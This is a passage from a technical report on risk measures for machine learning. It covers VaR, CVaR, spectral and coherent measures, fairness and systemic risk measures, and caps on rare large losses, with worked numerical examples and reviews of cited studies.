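# Properties beyond group fairness that risk measures for machine learning can target

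## What is a risk measure, and why ask for more than a low average loss?

A risk measure is a rule that turns a range of possible losses, each with its own probability, into a single number. The idea comes from finance, where banks and insurers have to decide how much capital to set aside against possible losses. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (Emmer, Kratz and Tasche, 2015) treats the number as this capital buffer. Over the last 25 years, risk measures have spread to engineering design, defence planning, statistics and machine learning (Royset, 2024, *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*). In machine learning, the losses are a model's errors. A developer can train a model to make the number small, or refuse to release a model whose number is above some limit.

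Fairness researchers adopted risk measures in 2019. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, applied a risk measure to a model's average losses for each demographic group, so that training would lower those averages and bring them closer together. Liu, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019), in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*, drew on psychology for a measure that copies the way people overweight rare extreme outcomes. Their models also performed more evenly across groups, but they called fairness "only one of such desiderata" and hoped to study the others. Fairness researchers still use risk measures, for instance in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026). To see what else risk measures could secure, we can start with what an average loss leaves out.

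### Loss and its average

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output is on one case, where larger is worse. It might be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one if the model is a classifier, or the squared difference between the forecast and the true value if the model forecasts a quantity. If we draw a case at random from those the model will be used on, its loss $L$ is a random quantity. The loss distribution describes how often each size of loss occurs, and its mean, $\mathbb{E}[L]$, is the expected loss.

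Nobody can compute $\mathbb{E}[L]$ exactly, because nobody has the full distribution of future cases. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, describe the classical way round this. The developer collects training examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$ from the same source as the future cases and picks the model $h$ that minimises the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h; z_i),$$

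where $\ell(h; z_i)$ is the loss of $h$ on example $z_i$. The method has the name empirical risk minimisation. (Confusingly, "risk" in that phrase just means expected loss.)

Averaging losses is convenient and sometimes appropriate. If a firm forecasts demand for thousands of products and cares only about the total cost of its errors, small errors on most products can offset large errors on a few. But a medical treatment policy can work well on average and still give one patient disastrous care, which good results for other patients do not offset. For this reason, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) argues that average performance is rarely a sufficient standard where safety is at stake. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) asks whether a passenger would happily board a self-driving car after being told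 that, on average, it does not crash.

Holland and Tanabe point to less dramatic failures, such as those in classification when one class is rare. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a program that always answers "no tumour" is right 99% of the time but useless. They also list under-represented groups, whose losses barely affect the average, and data that change between training and use.

Safe RLHF, for example, trains a language model on human judgements to maximise a score for helpfulness while keeping the expected score for harm under a cap. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object that a cap on the expectation guarantees nothing about rare severe outputs, such as a leak of private data. A model can stay under the cap by being slightly less harmful on thousands of ordinary requests while still being severely harmful on a few.

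Most useful risk measures lie between the average loss and the worst possible loss. Judging a model only by its worst case can make it too cautious. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a car whose only goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Sometimes the worst case cannot even rank the options. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the centre of a bell-shaped (normal) distribution under squared error. Every estimate has an infinite worst-case loss, because a draw can land arbitrarily far from it.

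### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The simplest way to look at the bad end of a loss distribution is to ask for a quantile. The value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest threshold that the loss stays at or below in at least a share $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) = \inf\{\,t : P(L \le t) \ge \alpha\,\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, then, nine cases in ten lose no more than the VaR. The formula is silent about the remaining tenth. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills the gap by averaging the loss over the worst share $1-\alpha$ of cases, or equivalently by averaging all the quantiles from $\alpha$ upwards:

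$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

With 1,000 test cases and $\alpha = 0.9$, the CVaR estimate is the average of the 100 largest losses. CVaR equals the expected loss at $\alpha = 0$ and approaches the worst-case loss as $\alpha$ rises to 1. It is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk or superquantile.

The level $\alpha$ often causes mistakes because papers define it in two ways. In this report, as in Emmer and colleagues, it is the share of cases outside the tail. In much of the machine learning literature, including Löhr and colleagues, Majumdar and Pavone, and *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), it is the share in the tail, so their CVaR at 0.1 is CVaR at 0.9 here.

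An example from Liu and colleagues shows how much the choice of risk measure matters. Model A has a loss of 0 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05, while Model B always has a loss of 5.01.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Lower risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 5 | 5.01 | A |
| VaR at 0.9 | 0 | 5.01 | A |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 50 | 5.01 | B |
| Worst case | 100 | 5.01 | B |

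Model A's 50 is the average loss over its worst tenth of cases, made up of the 5% that lose 100 and another 5% that lose nothing. Many texts instead define CVaR as the expected loss given that the loss is at least the VaR, which gives the wrong answer for model A. Its VaR is 0 and every case loses at least 0, so the conditional average is just the ordinary mean of 5. This definition works for continuous losses but can fail when many cases share the same loss, as they do whenever the loss is 0 or 1. Emmer and colleagues give a correction term for such ties, which here adds the missing 45.

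The result for VaR depends largely on the chosen level, because Model A's VaR is 0 at every level up to 0.95 and 100 immediately above it. Model A's VaR at 0.9 also doesn't depend on the size of the rare loss, and would still be 0 if that loss were a billion instead of 100. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example with two robot controllers. The first has a loss of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second has a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At level 0.7 the VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second controller, despite its 0.2 probability of losing ten billion.

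CVaR is much steadier in the two-model example. Up to level 0.95, model A's CVaR is $5/(1-\alpha)$, which exceeds model B's 5.01 once $\alpha$ is above about 0.002, so B has the lower CVaR at almost every level. But this is partly because the two averages are so close. Suppose B always lost 40 instead. Its CVaR at level 0.9 would still be lower than A's, 40 against 50, although its average loss would be eight times as high. Whether B would then be the better choice depends on how much a loss of 100 matters to the person who bears it, which CVaR doesn't take into account.

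Caution has a second cost, which concerns the model's own probabilities. For training, it helps to write CVaR as a minimum over a threshold $v$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{v}\Big\{ v + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - v,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $v$ is the VaR. Once $v$ is fixed, any loss below it counts as zero, so a model gains nothing from reducing such losses further. Löhr and colleagues work out how this affects a forecaster. Suppose that two outcomes have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and that the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Under expected loss, the best forecast is 0.8 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the best forecast is about 0.61 and 0.39. At 0.61 the loss on the likelier outcome is already down to 0.5, so the remaining probability is better used to reduce the loss if the unlikely outcome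 occurs. A user who reads 0.61 as an estimate of the true probability will be misled. Löhr and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the true probabilities are not optimal if some outcomes but not all have losses above the threshold.

### Spectral risk measures

CVaR gives equal weight to every case in the tail and none to the rest. Spectral risk measures allow a smoother scheme, in which the weight of a loss depends on its rank:

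$$\rho_\varphi(L) = \int_0^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,\varphi(u)\,du.$$

The weight function $\varphi$ is non-negative, never decreases, and integrates to one. A constant weight of 1 gives the expected loss, while a weight of 0 below $\alpha$ and $1/(1-\alpha)$ above it gives CVaR. An intermediate choice such as $\varphi(u) = 2u$ gives the worst case twice the weight it has in the mean and the best case no weight. Under that choice, model A has a risk of 9.75 and model B still has a risk of 5.01, since a constant loss has the same risk under any such $\varphi$.

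VaR does not belong to this family, because it puts all its weight on the single rank $\alpha$ and none on worse cases. A trimmed mean does not belong either, because it drops the largest losses as suspected data errors.

Acerbi, who introduced the family in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, saw no natural choice of $\varphi$ from a purely financial point of view and left it to the investor's own aversion to risk. Chittepu and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage. A medical system might need a weight function that rises steeply towards the worst outputs, while the operator of a general assistant could accept a flatter one. Someone still has to choose the function, and two people who agree on every fact about a model can choose differently.

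### Four axioms for a sensible measure

Any formula that returns a number could serve as a risk measure, so some risk measures are very bad. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four conditions that a measure $\rho$ should meet, and called measures that meet all four "coherent".

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | if $L_1 \le L_2$ in every case, then $\rho(L_1) \le \rho(L_2)$ | a model that never does worse is not riskier |
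| Translation invariance | $\rho(L + c) = \rho(L) + c$ | a fixed extra loss adds exactly itself |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(cL) = c\,\rho(L)$ for $c \ge 0$ | doubling every loss doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(L_1 + L_2) \le \rho(L_1) + \rho(L_2)$ | combining two sources of loss creates no extra risk |

Expected loss, worst-case loss, CVaR and every spectral risk measure with a non-decreasing weight are coherent.

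The mean plus the variance, a popular criterion in robotics, violates monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose loss is 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on which of four equally likely disturbances occurs, with one whose loss is 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, yet its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the second, because its loss of 1 increases the variance. A learning system trained on this criterion can therefore lower its mean plus variance by making its best results worse.

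Variance on its own breaks translation invariance. Add 10 to every loss and the variance does not move, so a model that is equally dreadful for everybody has a perfect score of zero. The point matters for fairness, where a criterion built only on the gap between groups has the same flaw; Williamson and Menon add the mean back in. (Majumdar and Pavone list the mean plus the variance as failing this axiom too. That is a slip. A constant raises the mean by exactly its own size and leaves the variance alone.)

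Positive homogeneity keeps the ranking of models from depending on the unit of loss. The entropic risk measure, $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, which is common in control engineering, satisfies the two axioms above but not this one. With $\gamma = 1$ and the losses given earlier, model A has an entropic risk of about 97, and model B's is far lower. If every loss is divided by a hundred thousand, as in a change from cents to thousands of dollars, A has the lower risk. An engineer can prevent this reversal by rescaling $\gamma$ along with the losses, but must remember to do so each time the unit changes.

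VaR satisfies these three axioms but not subadditivity. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Kisiala, 2015) shows this with two investments, and the same numbers work for software. Suppose a hospital uses one model to read scans and another to set doses. Each fails for 4% of patients, with a loss of 1,000 per failure, and they never both fail for the same patient. At level 0.95, each model has a VaR of 0, since 96% of patients suffer no loss from it. Together they harm 8% of patients, so the VaR of the combined loss is 1,000, which exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs. CVaR at the same level is 800 for each model and 1,000 for the pair, which is below the sum of 1,600. If a team checks each component against its own limit, a subadditive measure guarantees that the total risk is no more than the sum of the limits, but VaR does not.

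Subadditivity is also the axiom that people have most reason to doubt. In finance it expresses the benefit of diversification, because holding two assets together is no riskier than holding them separately. Majumdar and Pavone otherwise favour the axiom, but they ask what it means for a humanoid robot whose total penalty is the sum of a penalty for leaning and a penalty for looking away from its target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so there are no separate risks to compare with the combined risk. They leave open whether the axiom should hold for such low-level control. A similar doubt applies to any training loss that adds up several terms for a single output.

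Subadditivity is still useful in practice because, together with positive homogeneity, it makes the measure convex, meaning that the risk of a blend of two losses is no higher than the same blend of their risks. If the measure is also monotone, and the loss on each example is a convex function of the model's parameters, then the risk is convex in the parameters too, and training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Holland and Tanabe note that the mean plus the standard deviation, which is not monotone, lacks this guarantee. The guarantee helps with a linear classifier but does not apply to a neural network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters.

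The four axioms rule out some risk measures but leave many to choose from. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) recalls a theorem about coherent measures that depend only on the loss distribution, and not on which cases suffer which losses. Under a mild technical condition, each such measure equals the highest value across some set of coherent spectral measures. Someone who accepts all four axioms therefore still has to choose a weight function, or a set of them.

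### A general form for learning goals

Holland and Tanabe fold all of this into one template. First pick a criterion $C$, which is any function from a loss distribution to a number. Then pick a set $\mathcal{C}$ of values that would be acceptable. The learning algorithm, which turns $n$ random training examples into a model $h_n$, succeeds if

$$P\{\,C(h_n) \in \mathcal{C}\,\} \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The probability here covers the random draw of the training data and any randomness in the algorithm. It is easy to confuse with the level of a VaR or CVaR, which concerns the cases the model is used on after training. In "CVaR at 0.9 below 10, with probability 0.99", the 0.9 means that the bound of 10 applies to the average loss over the worst tenth of future cases, and the 0.99 means that at most one training run in a hundred will produce a model whose average loss on those cases is 10 or more.

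Ordinary machine learning is the special case in which $C$ is the expected loss and $\mathcal{C}$ contains every value within a small margin of the best achievable. For the two models above, requiring an expected loss of at most 5.005 admits A and excludes B, while requiring a CVaR at 0.9 of at most 10 admits B and excludes A. Holland and Tanabe also allow $\mathcal{C}$ to be a band around a target value instead of everything below a limit. This suits someone who wants predictable performance and would count a surprisingly good result as a deviation too.

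The template is deliberately broad enough to include the median, variance and skewness of the losses as well as CVaR, whether or not the measure is coherent. It takes the loss function as given, so if the loss omits some harm, no choice of $C$ can account for it. Writing a goal in this form also doesn't make it attainable. A criterion that depends on the worst thousandth of cases, for example, needs enough data to contain some of them. The template does require a developer to specify three things that "train it until the average is low" leaves out: which feature of the losses matters, how much of it is tolerable, and how sure the developer has to be.

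## Which properties can be written as a condition on a risk measure?

A risk measure can take average losses over groups of cases as well as losses on single cases. Williamson and Menon use one average loss per demographic group, so that a low risk means fairness between groups. The same formula expresses a different property if we replace the demographic groups with hospitals, raters or weeks. We start with fairness because Williamson and Menon gave a reason for each axiom they used, and we can check which reasons still hold for other properties.

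### Fairness as a small spread between groups

Let $S$ be a sensitive feature such as sex or race, and let $L_s$ be a model's average loss on group $s$. If we draw a group at random, with probability equal to its share of the population, its average loss $L_S$ is a random quantity whose mean is the ordinary expected loss. Williamson and Menon call a model perfectly fair if $L_S$ is constant, and approximately fair if some measure of its spread, $D(L_S)$, is below a tolerance. For training they add the mean to the spread and minimise

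$$\mathbb{E}[L_S] + \lambda\, D(L_S),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the price of unevenness.

Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of a group that makes up 90% of the population, and 25% of the other group. Its expected loss is 0.07 and the standard deviation of $L_S$ is 0.06, so its total at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.13. A classifier that misclassifies 10% of each group has a total of 0.10, so it ranks better even though it makes more mistakes overall.

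The standard deviation is only one way to measure spread. To narrow the choice, Williamson and Menon list seven axioms for the total, $R$. They include the four coherence axioms, with convexity in place of subadditivity.

| Axiom | Reason in the fairness case |
| --- | --- |
| Convexity | nobody can lower the total just by splitting the population into parts |
| Positive homogeneity | rescaling the loss leaves the best model unchanged |
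| Monotonicity | if no group's loss rises, the risk does not rise |
| Translation invariance | the same extra loss for every group changes the level but not the unfairness |
| Lower semicontinuity | the losses with risk at most $c$ form a closed set, which avoids trouble with limits |
| Aversity | $R(L_S) > \mathbb{E}[L_S]$ whenever group losses differ |
| Law invariance | only the sizes of the group losses and their probabilities matter, not which group bears which loss |

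They regard positive homogeneity as desirable but not essential, and argue that dropping any of the other properties causes problems. Aversity makes $R$ a fairness measure by penalizing every departure from equal group losses. It rules out the expected loss, which is coherent but unaffected by spread. Every other spectral risk measure satisfies it.

### Risk as expectation plus deviation

A theorem of Rockafellar and Uryasev, which Williamson and Menon borrow, connects the axioms to the training objective. It belongs to a framework called the risk quadrangle, after four linked quantities of which risk and deviation are two. For any random loss $Z$,

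$$R(Z) = \mathbb{E}[Z] + D(Z), \qquad D(Z) = R(Z) - \mathbb{E}[Z].$$

Here $D$ is a deviation measure, meaning it is convex, lower semicontinuous, never negative, and zero only when $Z$ is constant. $R$ is convex, lower semicontinuous and averse, and gives a constant loss its own value. Each such $D$ corresponds to exactly one such $R$, so choosing how to penalise unevenness is the same as choosing a risk measure. The factor $\lambda$ adds nothing new, because $\lambda D$ is also a deviation measure.

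The theorem also shows when the total is monotone. The condition is that $D(Z)$ never exceeds the gap between the largest possible loss and the mean. The standard deviation can fail it. Take the same two groups, nine tenths and one tenth of the population, and let both have a loss of 10. The mean is 10 and the deviation is 0. Now improve the model so that the smaller group's loss drops to 0 and nobody else's changes. The mean falls to 9, but the standard deviation rises to 3, and the total goes up from 10 to 12. (Williamson and Menon do exclude the mean plus the standard deviation from their class, but they say that it fails convexity. It is convex. What it lacks is monotonicity.)

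CVaR passes the test. Its deviation is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) - \mathbb{E}[Z]$, and in the example the CVaR stays at 10 after the improvement for any level $\alpha \ge 0.1$. It therefore neither penalizes nor rewards the improvement.

### CVaR across groups

With $n$ equally weighted groups, the CVaR of $L_S$ at level $\alpha$ is the average loss of the $n(1-\alpha)$ groups with the highest losses, if that number is whole. With ten groups and $\alpha = 0.8$, it averages the worst two. CVaR approaches the average loss across all groups as $\alpha$ goes to 0 and the loss of the worst group as $\alpha$ goes to 1. Williamson and Menon match these limits to two positions in political philosophy: John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges a society by its average welfare, and John Rawls's maximin principle, which gives priority to the worst-off.

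They tested the method on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset and on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the sensitive feature. They trained linear classifiers at levels of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, over 100 random splits into training and test data, and measured unfairness as the gap between the groups' true positive rates (for Adult, the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies). As $\alpha$ rose, the gap shrank and accuracy fell. On one split, the method balanced the two roughly as well as an earlier method designed for fairness between groups.

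This is modest evidence, because the objective evens out a training loss and the gap in true positive rates closed only as a by-product. In addition, five of the nine settings of $\alpha$ should differ only through the details of training, since with two equally weighted groups every level from 0.5 upwards gives the same objective, the loss of the worse-served group.

### Replacing the group

Nothing in the construction requires $S$ to be a demographic feature. Let it stand for anything that varies while the model is in use, and let $\nu$ be a probability distribution over its values. Combined with the template of Holland and Tanabe, this gives a general form for a property:

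$$P\{\rho(L_S) \le c\} \ge 1-\delta, \qquad S \sim \nu.$$

A complete specification has five parts: what varies ($S$), the risk measure ($\rho$), the threshold ($c$), the reference distribution ($\nu$) and the confidence ($1-\delta$). Changing only $S$ produces most of the properties people ask of a model.

| What varies | $L_s$ | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic group | average loss over its members | group fairness |
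| Single case | the loss itself | even performance, or safety against large losses |
| Data source, such as a hospital | average loss on its cases | robustness to changed data |
| Change to the input, such as noise or rewording | average loss on inputs changed that way | robustness to altered inputs |
| Rater | average loss by that person's judgement | acceptability to different people |
| Week or month | average loss in that period | steady performance over time |

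A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose three equally busy hospitals use the same model to read scans, and its error rates are 2%, 2% and 14% every month. Averaged over the hospitals, the loss is 6% every month, so the CVaR across months is 6% at every level and meets a limit of 8%. But the CVaR across hospitals at level 2/3 is the worst hospital's error rate, 14%, which exceeds the limit.

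The choice of reference distribution can also reverse a verdict. If the bad hospital supplies only 2% of the scans and we weight hospitals by their number of scans, the worst third consists mostly of scans from good hospitals, and the CVaR drops to about 2.7%. Williamson and Menon face the same choice with groups. By default they weight each group by its size, but their training formula for a finite sample weights all groups equally, and they allow a developer to give extra weight to a group that matters more. For the classifier with error rates of 5% and 25%, equal weights would give an average error of 15% instead of 7%.

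Confidence depends on how many values of $S$ a tester has observed, as well as on the number of cases. A million scans from three hospitals determine those three error rates very precisely, but they are a sample of only three if the claim is about hospitals in general. There is no formula for the threshold, and one way to set it is to ask the people affected. All of this assumes that somebody recorded $S$. Without group or source labels, a developer has only the distribution over single cases.

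### Single cases, and spread in both directions

Williamson and Menon point out that treating each case as its own group reproduces some older methods, such as training on the average of the $k$ largest losses. They tested this on the Adult dataset, using a nearly continuous census weight as the sensitive feature so that almost everyone was in a separate group. The margin scores, which measure how confidently the classifier labels each person correctly, were closer together at $\alpha = 0.9$ than at $\alpha = 0.1$.

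This evenness is one-sided. One model might always lose 5, while another loses 5 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both have a CVaR of 5 at level 0.9, because unusually small losses lie outside the tail. Someone who wants predictable performance might still prefer the first model.

Holland (2022), in *Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion*, proposed a family of criteria for this purpose, called threshold risks. In the version closest to CVaR, the risk is

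$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \eta\,\theta + \mathbb{E}\Big[\rho\Big(\frac{L-\theta}{\sigma}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

In this formula $\rho$ is a penalty function, not a risk measure. The threshold $\theta$ marks a typical loss, $\eta$ sets the weight on $\theta$, and $\sigma$ is a scale. CVaR has the same form, but its penalty is zero below the threshold, while Holland's grows on both sides. A shape parameter controls how fast Holland's penalty grows. At 2 the penalty is quadratic. Lower values reduce the effect of large deviations, and below 0 the penalty has an upper bound. If the shape parameter is below 1, the minimum over $\theta$ doesn't exist, so the developer has to fix $\theta$ in advance.

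With the quadratic penalty and $\eta = \sigma = 1$, the criterion is the mean plus half the variance, up to a constant. The constant model above then scores 5 and the other model scores 5.625. Like the mean plus the variance, the criterion is not monotone, but this is deliberate for this purpose. Threshold risks also do not fit the quadrangle, because the penalty term is positive even for a constant loss unless $\eta$ is zero.

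To contrast threshold risks with other measures, Holland drew 10,000 losses from a lopsided distribution with mean zero and then reversed their signs, which moved the long tail from the high side to the low side. At settings that emphasise the tail, the values of CVaR and other one-sided measures fell sharply, but those of the threshold risks did not.

Penalising very small losses has practical benefits. Holland simulated 500 labelled points, with 5% in the minority class and 5% of the labels wrong, and used a training loss that can become ever more negative as the classifier grows more confident in correct answers. Threshold risk reached a lower and more stable error rate than the one-sided measures and kept the classifier's weights small, because it penalised excessive confidence even in correct answers. In a regression on old Belgian telephone records that contain gross outliers, changing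 only the shape moved the fitted line from ignoring the outliers to following them. CVaR was always at least as sensitive to the outliers as ordinary least squares.

Holland trained linear classifiers on several benchmarks with cleaner data, including handwritten characters in 47 classes and types of forest cover. Moving the shape from 1 to 2 gradually shifted the test losses from those of ordinary training towards those of mean–variance training, with less spread but a higher mean. The share of wrong labels did not always follow the same pattern, so a developer who evens out the training loss can't assume that the errors people notice will also become more even.

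### What law invariance leaves out

Law invariance suits comparisons between groups, where Williamson and Menon want a gap to count the same whichever group is worse off. For individual cases, however, the axiom discards relevant information.

Suppose 1,000 people each use a model 100 times. A scattered model fails at random on 5% of uses, so most people see about five failures. A concentrated model fails every time for the same 50 people and never for anyone else. Over the 100,000 uses, both have a loss of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Every law-invariant measure therefore gives them the same score, including the mean, VaR, CVaR, spectral measures and Holland's threshold risk, whatever weights or level are chosen.

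Averaging each person's losses before applying the risk measure separates the two models. The CVaR at 0.9 over people is then about 0.09 for the scattered model and 0.5 for the concentrated one. This requires a record of who used the model and enough uses per person to estimate an average. The measure still doesn't depend on which 50 people the model fails, so its value would be the same if all 50 shared a disability.

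A pattern that depends on two features together can be hidden in a similar way. Suppose a model fails for 10% of women in one ethnic group and 10% of men in another, and for nobody else, and that all four combinations are equally common. Each sex and each ethnic group then has a failure rate of 5%, so the model looks fair on either feature alone.

Some properties depend on relations, such as the similarity between two people, that a table of losses does not contain. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2012, requires a model to treat similar people similarly. The difference between its outputs for two people must not exceed the distance between them under a similarity measure chosen for the task. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, recall the criticism of group fairness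 that motivated this definition. An employer can select equal shares of two groups by choosing qualified members of one and unqualified members of the other. A model with equal group statistics can also make arbitrary decisions about individuals, some of which would change if the developer retrained it with a different random seed.

A risk measure can still help with individual fairness, but someone has to supply the similarity measure first. The loss for a pair of people would then be the amount by which the difference in their outputs exceeds the distance between them. A limit on the CVaR of this loss over random pairs would be weaker than Dwork's condition, which covers every pair.

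Differential privacy, the standard formal definition of privacy, cannot be checked from the losses of one trained model. It requires that removing any one person's record from the training data barely changes the probability of any result. One model's losses contain no information about the models that training would have produced without a given record, so a test has to compare the training procedure's results on pairs of datasets. Counting leaks of private data as losses is also useful, but it captures only the leaks that a tester manages to provoke.

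Explainability is difficult to capture even with a risk measure that is not law invariant. A short list of rules and a huge neural network might give identical outputs on every input. Their losses would then be equal in every case, so even a measure that took account of who bears each loss would give both models the same value. To quantify explainability, a researcher would have to measure something else, such as how often people can predict the model's output after reading an explanation. A risk measure could then summarise those results across users.

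### Measures for vectors of losses

One partial remedy is to keep the losses separate and labeled instead of pooling them. Dentcheva and Tian do this with "systemic" risk measures, which take a vector of losses and return one number. The coherence axioms apply to these measures almost unchanged. Monotonicity, for example, now requires that the risk not fall if no component of the vector falls.

The paper's measure has three levels. It splits the data by true class (say, people who do and don't have public health insurance), then splits each class by group. An inner risk measure turns the losses for each group within a class into one number. A middle measure combines the groups within each class, and an outer measure combines the classes. The paper calls the inner risks "contextual" because each applies within one context, here a group. If the measures at all three levels are coherent, the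 whole measure satisfies the axioms for vectors.

At the middle level Dentcheva and Tian use the mean plus $\kappa$ times the average excess over the mean, with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. For two groups with shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of a class and inner risks $r_1$ and $r_2$, this comes to

$$\pi_1 r_1 + \pi_2 r_2 + \kappa\,\pi_1\pi_2\,|r_1 - r_2|.$$

With equal shares and $\kappa = 1$, a model with inner risks of 0.02 and 0.10 has a combined risk of 0.08, while a model with two inner risks of 0.06 has a combined risk of 0.06. If the inner risks are error rates, a law-invariant measure of the pooled errors would give both models the same score. Unlike the standard deviation, this penalty keeps the total monotone.

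An earlier version appeared in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2025), where the non-linear combination also helped when some training labels were wrong. On images of three handwritten digits with a tenth of the training labels wrong, it reached an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.730, compared with 0.698 for the best weighted sum of class risks.

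For fairness, the two papers report the ratio of the lowest to the highest true positive rate among the groups, where 1 is perfectly even. The baseline below is a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with no fairness term. In the drug-use and Adult tests, 20% of the training examples were deliberately given a wrong group label.

| Data | Groups | Plain classifier | Vector measure |
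| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug use (2025) | 2, by gender | 0.788 | 0.896 |
| Adult (2026) | 2, by sex | 0.833 | 0.946 |
| Adult (2026) | 3, by race | 0.743 | 0.874 |
| Health coverage (2026) | 2, by sex | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| Health coverage (2026) | 5, by race | 0.747 | 0.819 |
| Health coverage (2026) | 10, by sex and race | 0.565 | 0.665 |

The drug-use data cover only 1,885 people, and over 20 runs the vector measure's results overlapped heavily with those of a rival fair classifier, which averaged 0.869. The 2026 tests used 100 runs each and are more convincing. The corrupted labels made little difference on Adult, where the ratio by sex was 0.953 with clean labels, but an older method that limits the covariance between sex and the classifier's output did equally well. The advantage over rival methods was clearer with more groups. With ten groups, all three rivals gave less even results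 than the plain classifier, perhaps because they enforced constraints on groups with very few positive examples.

In the health-coverage tests, Dentcheva and Tian trained on data from California and tested on eight states. The vector measure had the best F1 score in five of them but was clearly worse in Florida, Georgia and Texas. With groups defined by sex, it scored 0.638 in Texas, against 0.674 for the plain classifier. The average scores over all eight states were almost equal, so "no cost in accuracy" is true on average but not in Texas.

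It is also unclear how much of the gain came from comparing groups. In tests that varied one $\kappa$ at a time, the middle level, which penalises gaps between groups, raised the ratio by sex on Adult from 0.851 to 0.950 but made almost no difference on the health-coverage data. There, the improvement came from the outer level, which evens out the risks of the two classes. One possible explanation is that the ratio between two groups' true positive rates moves closer to 1 when both rates rise by the same amount. If rates of 0.4 and 0.5 both rise by 0.3, for example, their ratio goes from 0.8 to 0.875 although the gap is the same.

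Dentcheva and Tian also measured unfairness within each group as inequality in benefits, giving each person a benefit of 0 for a false negative, 1 for a correct prediction and 2 for a false positive. Compared with the plain classifier, the vector measure reduced this inequality by 3% to 6% on Adult and by about 10% on the health-coverage data, whereas the rival methods slightly increased it. But the inequality index depends only on the distribution of benefits within each group, so it would not change if two members of a group swapped outcomes. A lower value therefore does not show that the model treats similar people alike.

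## How does a risk measure express safety against rare, large losses?

A developer who wants a model to be "rarely very bad" has to say how rarely and how bad. The most direct way is to name a loss $t$ that counts as very bad and cap its probability:

$$P(L > t) \le 1-\alpha.$$

Engineers call the requirement $P(L \le t) \ge \alpha$ a chance constraint. At $\alpha = 0.999$, it lets the loss $L$ exceed the threshold $t$ in at most one case in a thousand. It is equivalent to $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L) \le t$. *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024) similarly defines VaR as the least capital that keeps the probability of default below a chosen level.

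A chance constraint suits harms that either happen or don't, such as the leak of a password. When harms vary in severity, it doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds $t$. It is also hard to train on. For a classifier with a fixed training set, the share of examples with a loss above $t$ changes only when some example's loss crosses $t$, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, describe a related difficulty in finance, where the VaR of a sample can have many local minima.

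### Capping the average of the tail

A cap on CVaR, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) \le c$, accounts for the size of the worst losses. It also implies a chance constraint at $t = c$, because CVaR is never below VaR.

But CVaR ignores how losses are spread within the tail. A worst tenth in which every case loses 50 has the same CVaR as one in which half the cases lose 100 and the other half lose nothing. This becomes more serious when losses can be negative. Suppose a harmful output has a loss of 1, a good output has a loss of −1, and 5% of outputs are harmful. The worst tenth then contains equal numbers of harmful and good outputs, so CVaR at 0.9 is 0. If we multiply every loss by a million, CVaR is still 0, so a developer who requires a CVaR of at most 0 accepts both systems.

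Herdegen and colleagues trace this to positive homogeneity, which means that multiplying the losses by a positive factor multiplies the risk by the same factor. Scaling up the losses therefore never makes an acceptable risk, one of zero or less, unacceptable. CVaR avoids this problem if no loss is negative, because any system that sometimes causes harm then has a CVaR above zero, which grows as the losses are scaled up. VaR still has the problem, because it stays at 0 as long as the harm is rarer than $1-\alpha$. A developer whose harm scores can be negative can therefore set the negative scores to zero before computing CVaR.

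### Exponential penalties and optimised certainty equivalents

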